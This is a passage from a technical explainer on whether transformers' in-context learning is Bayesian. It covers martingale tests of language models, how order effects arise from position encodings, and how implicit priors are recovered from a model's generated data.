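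Ryabko's 2019 book adds a bound for finite sequences. After *n* symbols, the mixture's total expected loss exceeds the other predictor's by at most 8 log₂ *n* bits plus a much smaller term. For 1,000 symbols, the main term is about 80 bits, or 0.08 bits per symbol. The bound is uninformative for short prompts. Always predicting 0.5 for a binary sequence gives a loss at most *n* bits above that of the true process, and 8 log₂ *n* is larger than *n* up to 43 symbols. Ryabko also proves that no constant could replace the logarithm, because for some sets of processes every mixture's loss eventually exceeds another predictor's by more than any fixed amount.

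These results show that a mixture can perform as well as a given predictor, not that every predictor is a mixture. The mixture may look nothing like the predictor it matches. In one of Ryabko's examples, every hypothesis is a single fixed sequence in which the long-run share of ones is 1/3, so each hypothesis predicts every symbol with certainty. A countable mixture of them still achieves the same long-run loss as a coin of bias 1/3, about 0.92 bits per symbol. A theorist could not determine from performance alone whether the prior covers coins or predetermined sequences.

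The guarantee can also fail when the data come from outside the set. In *Things Bayes can't do* (2016), Ryabko constructs a set of processes for which some predictor does as well in the long run as the best member of the set, whatever the data. Yet every Bayesian mixture over the set does worse than the best member by a fixed amount per symbol on some data source. Such a set must be uncountable, so the problem doesn't arise for a finite list of tasks. An equal mixture of M processes gives any sequence at least 1/M of the probability that the best of them gives it, so it loses at most log₂ M bits in total, or 15 bits for 32,768 tasks.

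### What no prior permits

Once the likelihood is fixed, some behaviour does become impossible. For exchangeable binary data with a prior over the bias *θ*, the probability of a 1 is E[*θ*] and the probability of two 1s in a row is E[*θ*²]. Dividing one by the other gives

$$P(x_2 = 1 \mid x_1 = 1) = \frac{E[\theta^2]}{E[\theta]} = E[\theta] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}{E[\theta]} \;\ge\; E[\theta]$$

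A variance cannot be negative, so under any prior over coins, seeing a 1 never lowers the forecast of another 1. The same argument works after any context, with the posterior in place of the prior. No prior over coins therefore fits the model whose forecast drops from 0.5 to 0.3 after a 1.

If a head leaves the forecast unchanged, the variance is zero and the bias is already certain, so no later toss can change the forecast either. This rules out a model that ignores the first toss and then learns from the next ten.

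If the prompt is finite, an exchangeable forecast can fall after a head, as in the urn with two tickets, where it drops to zero. The largest possible fall shrinks quickly as the sequence gets longer. The variance of the number of heads in *N* exchangeable tosses cannot be negative, which limits how negatively correlated any two tosses can be. If the forecast starts at 0.5, the first head can lower it by at most 1/(2(*N* − 1)). With *N* = 40, the forecast can fall only to about 0.487, well above 0.3.

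For regression, assume as before that the noise is Gaussian, with the same variance *σ*² everywhere. Write *f*ₐ for *w*·*x*ₐ and D for the examples in the prompt. The prior can be anything for which the posterior variances are finite. The prediction at *x*ₐ is the posterior mean

$$E[f_a \mid D] = \frac{\int f_a \, e^{-\sum_j (y_j - f_j)^2 / 2\sigma^2}\, p(w)\, dw}{\int e^{-\sum_j (y_j - f_j)^2 / 2\sigma^2}\, p(w)\, dw}$$

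Now change the label at *x*_b slightly. Differentiating the exponential with respect to *y*_b multiplies it by (*f*_b − *y*_b)/*σ*², and the quotient rule gives

$$\frac{\partial E[f_a \mid D]}{\partial y_b} = \frac{E[f_a (f_b - y_b) \mid D] - E[f_a \mid D]\, E[f_b - y_b \mid D]}{\sigma^2} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w \cdot x_a,\, w \cdot x_b \mid D)}{\sigma^2}$$

The terms in *y*_b cancel and only a covariance remains. Covariances are symmetric, so if both points are in the prompt, the prediction at *x*ₐ must change with the label at *x*_b exactly as the prediction at *x*_b changes with the label at *x*ₐ. When the two points coincide, the covariance is a variance, so raising a label must not lower the prediction at that point.

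Both predictors from the regression experiments obey these rules. In the one-dimensional example with 0.5 and 2 on the task list, when the predictors have seen only one label, raising it from 1 to 1.01 raises the ridge prediction by 0.008 and the memorising prediction by about 0.013. The changes differ in size because the priors differ, but neither is negative.

Many reasonable procedures break the rules. One is a single softmax attention head, the basic component of a transformer, if it averages the labels according to how similar their inputs are to the query. Suppose there are three labelled inputs, where A and C are almost identical and B is further away. The raw similarity is 1 between A and C and between each input and itself, and 0.5 between B and the others. The head divides by the total similarity, so B's label gets a weight of 0.5/2.5 = 0.20 in the prediction at A, while A's label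 gets a weight of 0.5/2 = 0.25 in the prediction at B. No prior with constant Gaussian noise allows these two weights to differ. A deeper network can compensate for the difference, and one that matches ridge regression has done so.

A procedure that discards outliers breaks the other rule. As a label rises, the prediction at that point rises too, but it falls back once the label passes the cut-off and is discarded. A Bayesian who allowed for occasional huge errors could predict in much the same way, but only with a different likelihood.

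Obeying the response rules does not guarantee that a prior exists. Wurgaft and colleagues' fixed-weight average of the memorising predictor and ridge passes, because its responses are the same average of two covariances. It still fits no prior exactly. To see why, consider a single example with input 1. Under Gaussian noise the posterior mean is

$$y + \sigma^2 \frac{d}{dy} \log m(y)$$

where *m*(*y*) is the density that the prior and the noise together give to the label. If the two predictors have densities *m*₁ and *m*₂, a prior for their average would need a density proportional to *m*₁^λ *m*₂^(1−λ), with λ the weight on the memorising predictor. Any density that comes from adding Gaussian noise to something extends smoothly to complex values of *y*. But with two tasks on the list, *m*₁ is a sum of two bell curves, which has simple zeros at some complex values, and a fractional power is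 not smooth there. Barring coincidences, longer lists have the same problem. If that average described the networks in the middle range exactly, then, they would not be Bayesian over regression tasks with any prior, although some prior might come close.

### A sensible estimator without a prior

Suppose a statistician has accident counts for several hundred road junctions. Each count follows a Poisson distribution with its own rate, and the rates come from an unknown distribution between 0 and some maximum *A*. One standard method, nonparametric maximum likelihood, finds the distribution of rates that makes the observed counts most probable. It then uses that distribution as the prior and outputs the posterior mean of each junction's rate.

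Every step looks Bayesian, except that the prior comes from the same data that will update it. Cannella, Teh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Universal priors* that the resulting estimator is inadmissible whenever *A* is a whole number of at least 3, meaning that some other estimator is at least as accurate for every distribution of rates and more accurate for some.

No fixed prior gives this estimator. If every junction has the same count *x*, the most probable explanation is that every rate equals *x*, so the method estimates exactly *x*. Suppose the largest rate allowed, *A*, is 3 and every count is also 3. The method then estimates 3 for every junction. A Bayesian estimate is an average of possible rates, none of which exceeds 3, so it can equal 3 only if all the weight is on 3. Positive counts rule out only a rate of zero, so the prior itself must have excluded every rate strictly between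 0 and 3. With that prior, the estimates would also be 3 if every count were 2, but the method estimates 2.

Cannella and colleagues extend the argument to limits of Bayes estimators whose priors treat the rates as independent draws from a common unknown distribution. The method's inadmissibility then follows from the complete class theorem. Inadmissibility does not make the method bad in practice, and they use it as a strong baseline. Three transformers pretrained on simulated counts beat it on both families of test distributions when the test sequences had length 512, as in training.

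On any one prompt, this estimator is exactly Bayesian, with a prior that one can write down. But the prior changes from prompt to prompt, so the estimator's failure to be Bayesian shows only when prompts are compared. A theorist who fits a new prior to each of a network's prompts would miss this failure.

### Which versions of the charge succeed

The claim that a transformer is Bayesian with respect to some prior over arbitrary processes is unfalsifiable. The charge of unfalsifiability also mostly applies when the only evidence is that the network predicts well, because good predictors usually perform about as well as some Bayesian predictor.

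The objection that some prior can always be found fails against the claim that one prior over tasks, with one stated likelihood, accounts for a network's outputs on all prompts. That claim rules out a predicted probability of heads that falls after a head, unequal responses between two labelled points, and the maximum likelihood estimator above. The objection could return if a theorist answered each failure by changing the likelihood, for example by replacing independent tosses with alternating ones or Gaussian noise with heavier-tailed noise.

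That is harder to do in the regression experiments, because the experimenters chose the noise. A network might have learned the wrong noise level, but *σ*² only scales the responses, so the symmetry and sign rules hold for any constant Gaussian noise. These rules cannot determine which prior a network has, because the memorising predictor and ridge are both exactly Bayesian, and a network that copied either would pass.

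## Can the Bayesian claim be tested without naming a prior?

If a model breaks the sign and symmetry rules for regression, a theorist can still defend the Bayesian claim by changing the likelihood. A violation of the martingale property is harder to explain away because the property holds for every prior and every likelihood under which the examples are independent draws from one distribution given the task. An experimenter can check it using only the model's outputs.

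### The martingale property

Suppose a model reads some tosses, forecasts the next one, generates a toss from that forecast and adds it to the prompt. The generated toss carries no information about the real coin. The new forecast may be higher or lower than the old one, but averaged over the tosses the model might have generated, it has to equal the old one. For a context *c* and any item *y*,

$$\sum_{a} q(a \mid c)\, q(y \mid c, a) = q(y \mid c)$$

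For any sequence model, the left side is the probability of *y* two places after *c*. If the items are exchangeable under the model, swapping the next two does not change their joint probability, so *q*(*a*, *y* | *c*) equals *q*(*y*, *a* | *c*). Summing *q*(*y*, *a* | *c*) over *a* gives *q*(*y* | *c*), the right side. Repeating the argument extends the result to continuations of any length.

The table applies the rule to four forecasters. The first three have seen 3 heads in 4 tosses. The third, from the discussion of de Finetti's theorem, switches priors between even and odd numbers of tosses. The fourth currently forecasts 0.70 and moves its forecast a tenth of the way towards the outcome of each new toss.

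| Forecaster | Forecast of heads now | After generating a head | After generating a tail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 0.667 | 0.714 | 0.571 | 0.667 |
| Half on 0.25, half on 0.75 | 0.700 | 0.732 | 0.625 | 0.700 |
| Switches priors | 0.700 | 0.748 | 0.732 | 0.743 |
| Moves a tenth of the way | 0.700 | 0.730 | 0.630 | 0.700 |

A forecaster who switches priors fails the test. A clear failure rules out every prior over tasks in which the items are independent and identically distributed given the task, whatever the prior's shape. It doesn't rule out priors over processes in which order matters, such as the hidden Markov models in Xie and colleagues' account of in-context learning.

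Passing the test does not identify the prior, since the first two forecasters have different priors and both pass. The fourth forecaster also passes, even though no prior over coins could produce its forecasts. It gives recent tosses more weight, so starting from 0.50, it forecasts 0.495 after heads then tails and 0.505 after tails then heads.

### Coins, Gaussians and patients

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) applied this test to language models in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They motivate it with the example of a drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients and a company that asks a language model to generate the rest. If the martingale property fails, the prediction for a given patient can depend on whether the model generates that patient's result 51st or 100th, even though the order is arbitrary.

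In its simplest form, the test has four steps:

1. Give the model the observed data and record its forecast.
2. Let the model generate further data points, adding each one to the prompt.
3. Record the forecast again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and compare the average later forecast with the first.

Falck and colleagues used the generated values instead of the forecasts. Their first statistic is the mean of the first half of a continuation minus the mean of the second half, averaged over continuations. It should be zero apart from sampling noise. The second compares products of neighbouring values with products of values further apart. For a Bayesian with a prior over coins, the probability that two generated tosses are both heads is the posterior average of *θ*², however far apart they are, so this statistic should also be close to zero.

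They used three kinds of data:

- tosses of a coin with bias 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7;
- draws from a Gaussian with variance 1 and mean −1, 0 or 1;
- short patient records in words, where the chance of a disease was 0.7 with fever and 0.3 without.

The prompts stated that the data were independent. For the coins and Gaussians, each prompt contained 20, 50 or 100 values, and the model generated 200 continuations per setting, each with half or twice as many values as the prompt. To measure sampling noise, Falck and colleagues ran the same procedure 300 times on an exact Bayesian predictor and took the range of its statistics. This predictor needs a prior, but the choice hardly matters. In one coin setting, replacing the uniform prior with one that strongly favours tails changed the range by only about 0.0001.

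The models were Llama 2 and Mistral (both with 7 billion parameters), GPT-3 (in two sizes), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. After 50 observed tosses, most models passed when they generated 25 more. The main exception was GPT-4, which failed on the coins with bias 0.3 and 0.5. Failures were more common with 100 generated tosses. When Llama 2 and Mistral were given 100 tosses and generated 1,000, their continuations drifted steadily towards heads.

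Part of the difference between short and long continuations comes from the test itself. For a fair coin, sampling noise alone moves the first statistic by up to about 0.028 in either direction when the continuations have 25 tosses, and by about 0.014 when they have 100. The short test can therefore miss a drift that the long test detects. Small errors also accumulate. A model with a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each step goes wrong somewhere in 22 per cent of 25-toss continuations and 63 per cent of 100-toss ones. Falck and colleagues made this point, so they restricted their main tests to fairly short continuations and removed outlying ones.

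The failures on long sequences are therefore strong evidence that the models are not exactly Bayesian over independent tosses, but weaker evidence that they are far from it. How much error is acceptable depends on the use. For example, after 50 tosses of a fair coin, the posterior variance of the bias under a uniform prior is only about 0.005, so an inconsistency of 0.005 in the second statistic would be as large as the uncertainty the continuations are supposed to measure.

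On Gaussian data with mean −1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, even with short continuations. With mean 0, the models often passed when the continuations were short. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on the patient records.

GPT-3.5 passed the martingale check on the Gaussian data with mean −1, but the numbers it generated had a variance of only 0.71. Under any prior over the mean, the variance of a forecast is the noise variance of 1 plus the variance due to uncertainty about the mean, so it can't be below 1. A likelihood with a smaller noise variance could explain this result, though the prompt had stated the variance. A model can therefore pass the martingale check without matching any prior under the likelihood the experimenter assumed.

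GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worst overall, and they were the only models with instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests. Falck and colleagues suspect that this training made them less Bayesian. When they fine-tuned the smaller GPT-3 on 10,000 sequences of coin tosses, with biases drawn uniformly, it came closer to satisfying the martingale property but still failed some checks.

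All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are evidence about an older generation of language models.

### How fast uncertainty shrinks

The same continuations give a second test. The share of heads in each continuation estimates the coin's bias, and the spread of these estimates across continuations reflects how uncertain the model is about that bias. For smooth priors, the spread should shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*, so four times as many observed tosses should halve it.

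Falck and colleagues tried this with a fair coin and continuations half as long as the observed data. The spread shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident after few tosses. They argue that an unusual prior could not explain GPT-3.5's results, because a prior strong enough to produce its early confidence would also keep the spread small later. Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian curve but did not match it.

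This test is less general than the first because it excludes some priors. If a memorising predictor has two coins on its list, its posterior converges on the right one exponentially fast. Its estimates would vary less than those of the reference model, even though it is exactly Bayesian.

The measured spread is also only weakly sensitive to the model's uncertainty about the bias. With *n* observed tosses of a fair coin, that uncertainty contributes a variance of about 0.25/*n*, while the randomness of *n*/2 generated tosses contributes 0.5/*n*. A model that was certain of the bias would still produce about 82 per cent of the expected spread.

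### Averaging over orderings

A Bayesian who treats the examples in a prompt as exchangeable must make the same predictions whatever order they come in. Most transformers receive position encodings, which mark where each item stands in the prompt. Ye and colleagues point out that a transformer with these encodings does not automatically make the same predictions when its examples are reordered.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that this rules out exact equivalence with such a Bayesian. They argue that a forecaster's log loss is what matters in practice, and that order effects are a measurable part of it. Let *b* be the Bayesian forecast, *q*ᵍ the model's forecast when the examples come in order *g*, and *q̄* the average of *q*ᵍ over orderings. Then

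$$\mathbb{E}_g\, \mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, q^g) = \mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, \bar q) + J, \qquad J \ge 0$$

The left side is the average extra loss from using a single ordering. On the right, the first term is the extra loss of the averaged forecast, and *J* is the added loss from not averaging. Suppose the Bayesian forecast is 0.7 and the model outputs 0.6 for one ordering and 0.8 for the other. The averaged forecast then equals the Bayesian one, although the forecast for each prompt does not, and *J* is about 0.025 nats.

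To find where the order effects come from, Chlon and colleagues trained small transformers on coin tosses. Without position encodings, reordering the tosses changed nothing beyond rounding error, while all four kinds of encoding produced small order effects. The networks without encodings were insensitive to order by design, because they pooled their inputs in a way that ignores order unless encodings are added. An ordinary language model processes each item using only the items before it, so removing the encodings would not be enough to eliminate order effects.

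They also changed the position numbers inside Qwen2.5-7B, a language model from 2024, so that the numbering restarted with each example. The variance of its forecasts across orderings of the examples fell by a factor of 21, but its loss rose slightly. On a control task where the first example had a special meaning, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66. Position encodings thus cause much unwanted order sensitivity, but the model also depends on them when order matters.

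The forecasts were close to Bayesian ones. After 256 coin tosses, Qwen2.5-7B's extra loss was 0.020 bits per toss with a single ordering, and the averaged forecast was about 0.002 bits from the Bayesian reference. Chlon and colleagues mixed a uniform component, with 1 per cent of the weight, into these forecasts before scoring them.

Averaging does make one test impossible to fail. An average over all orderings depends only on the numbers of heads and tails, whatever the model, so it is automatically indifferent to order. The martingale test, however, becomes stronger. Let *p* be the averaged forecast of heads at some counts, and let *p*_H and *p*_T be the forecasts after one more head or tail. The martingale property requires *p* *p*_H + (1 − *p*) *p*_T = *p*, which rearranges to

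$$p\,(1 - p_H) = (1 - p)\, p_T$$

The left side is the probability of heads then tails, and the right side is the probability of tails then heads. If the two sides agree at all counts for averaged forecasts of coin tosses, every ordering of a sequence has the same probability, and de Finetti's theorem guarantees a prior over coins that produces those forecasts. The forecaster who switches priors would still fail this test, because its forecasts already ignore order and averaging does not change them.

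A fair test of the reply would therefore average over orderings at every step and then apply the martingale test. Chlon and colleagues did not generate continuations. Falck and colleagues came somewhat closer. They reshuffled the observed data for each continuation in their martingale tests, so one unlucky ordering cannot explain the failures they found. But each continuation kept its own ordering throughout, so we can't tell from their results whether a forecast averaged over orderings at every step would pass.

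Moving from the martingale property to loss weakens the test, because the extra loss is measured against a particular Bayesian predictor and the experimenter has to name a prior again. For coins, Chlon and colleagues used the prior that amounts to adding half a head and half a tail to the counts. After 77 heads in 256 tosses, this prior gives the next toss a 0.3016 probability of heads and the uniform prior gives it 0.3023, so a good match at that length does not favour either prior.

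Shorter prompts are more informative. After four tosses, Qwen2.5-7B's averaged forecast was 0.011 bits from the reference, 0.028 from the forecast with a uniform prior, and 0.145 from the plain share of heads. This is decent evidence that the model smooths its estimates as a Bayesian would. The comparison between the two priors is less stable, and for the larger Qwen2.5-14B it slightly favoured the uniform prior after 64 tosses.

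A model can also have a small loss despite substantial violations. Chlon and colleagues prove a bound on how far forecasts from different orderings can differ for a given average extra loss. At 0.020 bits, the bound allows a typical difference of 0.17. A model that lost an extra 0.020 bits on each of 100 tosses would lose 2 bits in total, so it would typically give the whole sequence a quarter of the probability that the Bayesian reference gave it. A model can therefore have low loss on the next toss and still show the drift in long continuations.

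### Tables instead of text

TabPFN is a prior-data fitted network, so it is trained to make Bayesian predictions. It also avoids the problem of ordering, because it is designed so that the order of a table's rows doesn't affect its predictions. It should therefore have the martingale property if any widely used transformer does.

TabPFN apparently falls slightly short of the martingale property. *TabMGP* (Ng, Fong and colleagues, 2025) used TabPFN to generate further rows, and the plots showed small departures from the property. The paper also reports departures from a weaker condition, which allows some drift as long as it stays below a bound that shrinks to zero. The ranges computed from the generated data still contained the true values about as often as they should. Useful uncertainty estimates therefore evidently don't require an exact prior, and good coverage doesn't prove that TabPFN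 has one.

Nagler and Rügamer (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, more cautiously used TabPFN only for the first forecast, citing the failures that Falck and colleagues had found in other transformers. They then generated the rest with a simple formula that guarantees the martingale property.

Other researchers have asked how much drift is acceptable. Let *b*ₖ be the average change in a forecast when the model adds its own *k*th item, given everything before it. The martingale property requires every *b*ₖ to be zero. A quasi-martingale has to satisfy only

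$$\sum_{k \ge 1} \mathbb{E}\,|b_k| < \infty$$

The total drift is finite if the drift at step *k* is 1/*k*², but not if it is 1/*k*. When the total is finite, the forecasts still converge over a long continuation, and the distribution of their limits can serve as a posterior, which matters for sampling the implicit prior from the model's outputs. A finite total does not guarantee that forecasts on short prompts are exactly Bayesian.

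Fortini, Ng and colleagues (2026) used this condition to derive uncertainty estimates in *A Principled Framework for Uncertainty Decomposition in TabPFN*. They later reported that their attempts to verify the condition for TabPFN were inconclusive because noise from the simulated rows overwhelmed the drift.

In the coin example, one more toss after the first 100 typically moves a forecast by about 0.005, so detecting an average drift of 0.0001 would take roughly 10,000 simulated tosses at that point in the sequence. If the drift shrinks like 1/*k*², detecting it after 1,000 tosses would take about a million. The absolute value in the condition makes testing harder, because noisy estimates of a zero drift have a positive average size and can add up to an apparent violation. Even precise estimates would cover only finitely many terms of an infinite sum.

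Aswadi and colleagues likewise conclude that nobody yet has a practical test of these conditions for trained transformers of this kind. In a later version of their paper, Fortini and colleagues replaced the quasi-martingale condition with a weaker one that lets upward and downward drifts cancel. For example, a drift that alternates between +1/*k* and −1/*k* can satisfy the new condition but not the old one. They did not test whether TabPFN meets the new condition, and the same noise would interfere with such a test.

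They tested it on two small transformers trained on coin tosses. A toss has only two possible outcomes, so the drift can be computed without sampling. It is *p* *p*_H + (1 − *p*) *p*_T − *p*, which requires three forecasts. Both networks were consistent with the weaker condition, though the one trained for 600 steps showed more drift than the one trained for 50,000. Neither met the stricter form of the quasi-martingale condition that the original uncertainty estimates had required. The same calculation would work for a language model predicting coin tosses if the experimenter can read its token probabilities.

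## Can the prior be recovered from the model's own outputs?

If a transformer's forecasts of coin tosses pass the tests for exchangeability, de Finetti's theorem guarantees that some prior over biases produces them, but it doesn't identify that prior. Very different priors can give the same forecasts on every prompt an experimenter tries, and in regression a change in the prior can offset a change in the noise.

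### What short sequences reveal

Under a prior over coins, the probability of *n* heads in a row is E[*θ*ⁿ], the *n*th moment of the prior. The probability of any other sequence of *n* tosses also depends only on the first *n* moments. Heads then tails, for example, has probability E[*θ*] − E[*θ*²]. Ye and Bickel (2021) point out in *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* that even unlimited sequences of this length give no other information about the prior.

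Take a uniform prior and a prior with half its weight on a bias of 0.211 and half on 0.789 (more exactly, ½ ± 1/(2√3)):

| | Uniform prior | Half on 0.211, half on 0.789 |
|---|---|---|
| First moment | 0.5000 | 0.5000 |
| Second moment | 0.3333 | 0.3333 |
| Third moment | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| Fourth moment | 0.2000 | 0.1944 |
| Forecast of heads after three heads | 0.80 | 0.778 |

Any given sequence of up to three tosses has the same probability under both priors, although one prior allows all biases and the other only two. Their predictions first differ on the fourth toss. After three heads, the probability of a fourth is the prior's fourth moment divided by its third, which is 0.80 for the uniform prior and 0.778 for the two-bias prior.

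Longer sequences narrow the range of possible priors. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, measure the distance between two priors as the average distance probability must move to turn one into the other. In the example above, this distance is 0.13. They prove that two priors with the same first *t* moments are at most π/*t* apart, though some such pairs are at least 1/(2*t*) apart. With 255 tosses, the distance is at most about 0.012.

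That guarantee holds only if the moments are exact. If they contain errors, the bound grows by 3ᵗ times the sum of the errors, and 3ᵗ is 59,049 for ten tosses. This is a worst case, but a trained network's forecasts always contain some error, and the errors compound. If each of ten forecasts is 1 per cent too high, the tenth moment is about 10 per cent too high.

Assumptions about the prior can make up for a lack of data. According to *Convergence of de Finetti's mixing measure in latent structure models* (2020), sequences of length 2*k* − 1 are enough to recover a prior with *k* distinct values. That means three tosses for a list of two coins and 15 for a list of eight. But if an experimenter wrongly assumed a list of two coins and looked only at sequences of three tosses, biases of 0.211 and 0.789 would perfectly fit a network whose prior was uniform.

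*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) uses even shorter sequences. It describes asking language models for a coin flip in 50 different wordings, and concludes that all the models have priors biased towards heads. But a first forecast gives only the mean of the prior. A forecast of 0.7 for heads fits a prior in which every coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and also one in which 70 per cent of coins are two-headed and the rest two-tailed. After a single head, the first prior would still give a forecast of 0.7, and the second would give 1.

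### Trading the prior against the noise

In regression, the outputs leave some ambiguity about the prior however long the prompt is, because ridge predictions depend only on the ratio of the noise variance to the prior variance. Raventós and colleagues used a noise variance of 0.25 and a prior variance of 1, but 25 and 100 would give the same predictions on every prompt. Their networks output only a single number per prediction, so nobody could use the outputs alone to distinguish these cases.

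A network that outputs a whole distribution reveals more about the prior than one that outputs only a point prediction. Suppose the task is one-dimensional and the prompt contains one example with input 1. Doubling both the prior variance and the noise variance leaves the ridge estimate unchanged but raises the variance of the forecast for another input of 1 from 0.45 to 0.90.

A change in the shape of the prior can also be offset by a change in the shape of the noise. Suppose again that there is one example with input 1, so its label is *w* plus noise, and that *w* and the noise are independent draws from the same distribution. By symmetry, each accounts for half the label on average, so the posterior mean of *w* is half the label. This holds for any distribution with a finite mean. A Laplace prior with Laplace noise therefore gives the same prediction here as a Gaussian prior with Gaussian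 noise.

Fixing the noise removes this freedom. *Multivariate Priors and the Linearity of Optimal Bayesian Estimators under Gaussian Noise* (Barnes, Dytso and colleagues, 2024) reviews the known result that, under Gaussian noise of known variance, the posterior mean is the same multiple of the data for all possible data only if the prior is Gaussian. The multiple also determines the prior's variance. If the noise variance is 0.25 and the predictor multiplies a single label by 0.8, the prior variance must be 0.25 × 0.8/0.2 = 1.

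The result depends on the loss as well as the noise. Barnes and colleagues show that it also holds for absolute error. For losses that grow faster than squared error, such as the fourth power of the error, they show that infinitely many other priors also give a linear predictor. Raventós and colleagues trained with squared error and Gaussian noise, so if one of their networks matched ridge regression on every possible prompt and had learned the right noise level, its prior would have to be the standard Gaussian. But they tested only typical prompts, and the match was approximate.

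### Different shapes with the same mean

Two priors can also agree on one prompt by chance. Aswadi and colleagues give an example with two regression coefficients and a single observation, with input (1, 1) and output 1. They compare a Gaussian prior with a spike-and-slab prior, which gives each coefficient a substantial probability of being close to zero. The Gaussian posterior has a single peak at (0.5, 0.5). The spike-and-slab posterior mostly favours coefficients near (1, 0) or (0, 1), but its mean is also (0.5, 0.5).

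For a new input of (1, −1), both priors therefore give a mean prediction of 0. The full forecasts differ greatly, since the Gaussian prior makes outputs near 0 the most likely and the spike-and-slab prior makes them unlikely compared with outputs near 1 or −1. Aswadi and colleagues conclude that comparing predictions is a fragile way to identify a posterior, and that researchers should compare distributions over tasks instead.

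The example is a good reason not to rely on a few prompts, but it doesn't rule out using mean predictions to separate the two priors. *A General Derivative Identity for the Conditional Mean Estimator in Gaussian Noise* (2021) proves that, for Gaussian noise with a fixed covariance, the posterior mean as a function of the data uniquely determines the prior. Here an experimenter could use the input (1, 0) and vary the label. A Gaussian prior shrinks every label by the same proportion, while a spike-and-slab prior shrinks small labels heavily and large ones only slightly.

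### Letting the model generate its own data

Aswadi and colleagues recover distributions over tasks with predictive Monte Carlo, a method that the statisticians Sandra Fortini and Sonia Petrone introduced in 2020. It has four steps:

1. Start with an empty prompt to study the prior, or with some observed data to study the posterior.
2. Sample the next item from the model's forecast, add it to the sequence, and continue for dozens or hundreds of items.
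3. Fit the latent task to the completed sequence. For a coin, the fitted value is the share of heads.
4. Repeat many times from the same starting point and collect the fitted values.

The fitted values are approximate samples from the implicit prior if the prompt was empty, and from the implicit posterior otherwise. For example, if a forecaster with a uniform prior generates coin tosses from its own forecasts, the first toss is equally likely to be heads or tails, but a head raises the next probability of heads to 0.67 and a second head raises it to 0.75. Early tosses therefore push each sequence towards its own long-run share of heads, and across many sequences these shares spread evenly between 0 and 1, which matches the uniform prior.

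If the prior put all its weight on 0.211 and 0.789, the shares would instead cluster around those two values. After 450 tosses, each cluster would have a standard deviation of about 0.02, so the method easily separates two priors that assign the same probability to every sequence of three tosses. It uses only the model's forecasts and works because it collects them over long sequences. It assumes that the generated data are at least approximately exchangeable in the long run, which nobody has verified for these networks.

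Aswadi and colleagues first tried the method on a small transformer trained on tosses of coins with uniformly distributed biases. 1,000 continuations of an empty prompt, each 450 tosses long, gave a nearly uniform prior. When the prompt had 5 heads in 32 tosses, the fitted values closely followed the exact posterior.

They then trained networks on finite lists of tasks from three families:

- In regression, the latent task is a vector of eight numbers, as in the original experiment. The experimenters draw each new input, the network generates the output, and least squares fits the vector. The network outputs probabilities for 256 intervals instead of a single number, so that they can sample from it.
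- In the urn task, each sequence consists of draws from an urn with 12 kinds of ball, and the latent task is the proportion of each kind.
- In the Markov chain task, a sequence moves between ten states, and the latent task is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. Order matters here, so a related theorem by Diaconis and Freedman replaces de Finetti's.

### What the samples show

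The table gives the results for networks trained on short task lists.

| | Regression | Urns | Markov chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the list | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Items in the prompt | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Items generated after the prompt | 56 | 239 | 400 |
| Prior from an empty prompt | Matches the task list | Matches the task list | Matches the task list, less closely |
| Posterior, prompt from a listed task | Memorising | Memorising | Memorising, less closely |
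| Posterior, prompt from a new task | Neither | Memorising | Memorising, less closely |

The empty-prompt result is the most direct evidence so far about an implicit prior. Given no examples, a network trained on eight regression vectors generated data that fitted those eight vectors. The result does not depend on the experimenters assuming that the prior was a list.

In all three families, the recovered posterior moved from the memorising posterior towards the generalising one as the list grew. Aswadi and colleagues also followed single networks through training. With 32 tasks in regression and urns, and 8 in Markov chains, the recovered posterior first approached the generalising one and later turned back towards the memorising one. The earlier findings about task diversity and transient generalisation therefore hold for the recovered posterior as well as for predictions.

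For long lists, the recovered prior is much less informative, because the two candidates become nearly the same distribution. Aswadi and colleagues measure the difference with the squared energy distance, which is zero only for identical distributions. In eight dimensions, the squared energy distance between a list of M random vectors and the Gaussian that generated them averages about 3.9/M. This average is 0.48 for 8 tasks. For 65,536 tasks, their longest list, it is 0.00006, which is far too small to detect with the 3,000 samples they drew from each prior.

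Looking at individual samples would be more sensitive. With 56 generated pairs, noise in the least-squares fit typically shifts a vector by about 0.2. If a network's prior were a list of 32,768 tasks, each fitted vector should therefore be about 0.2 from a listed task, whereas a vector drawn from the Gaussian would typically be about 0.9 from the nearest one.

### The regression result that matches neither prior

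When the network trained on eight regression vectors received a prompt from a new task, the samples matched neither the memorising nor the generalising posterior. Aswadi and colleagues offer two explanations and say they do not know which is right. The network may behave like neither predictor on such prompts, or its generated data may violate the method's conditions, in which case the samples do not represent a posterior.

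The length of the continuations may also contribute. The least-squares fit pools the 8 pairs in the prompt with the 56 the network generates. If the network were an exact memorising predictor, the prompt would follow the new task and the continuation would follow a listed one. The fitted vector would then lie, on average, an eighth of the way from the listed task to the new one. With eight random tasks on the list, this shift is roughly 0.3, which is larger than the noise in the fit.

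Prompts from listed tasks avoid this problem because the prompt and the continuation follow the same vector. The problem is also smaller for urns, where the prompt supplies only 16 of the 255 draws. The shift could therefore explain why only the regression network appears to match neither posterior, although it might be too small to explain the whole mismatch. Running the same procedure on the exact memorising predictor would show how much of the mismatch the shift explains.

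Similar effects probably weaken the match for Markov chains. Aswadi and colleagues attribute the weaker match to the number of quantities to recover, 90 in all, and the small size of the network. They also left the probability of the first state out of their reference posteriors and added one to every transition count before computing the probabilities. A continuation of 400 steps visits each state about 40 times, so a true transition probability of 0.5 would be estimated as 21/50, or 0.42, even for a perfect predictor.

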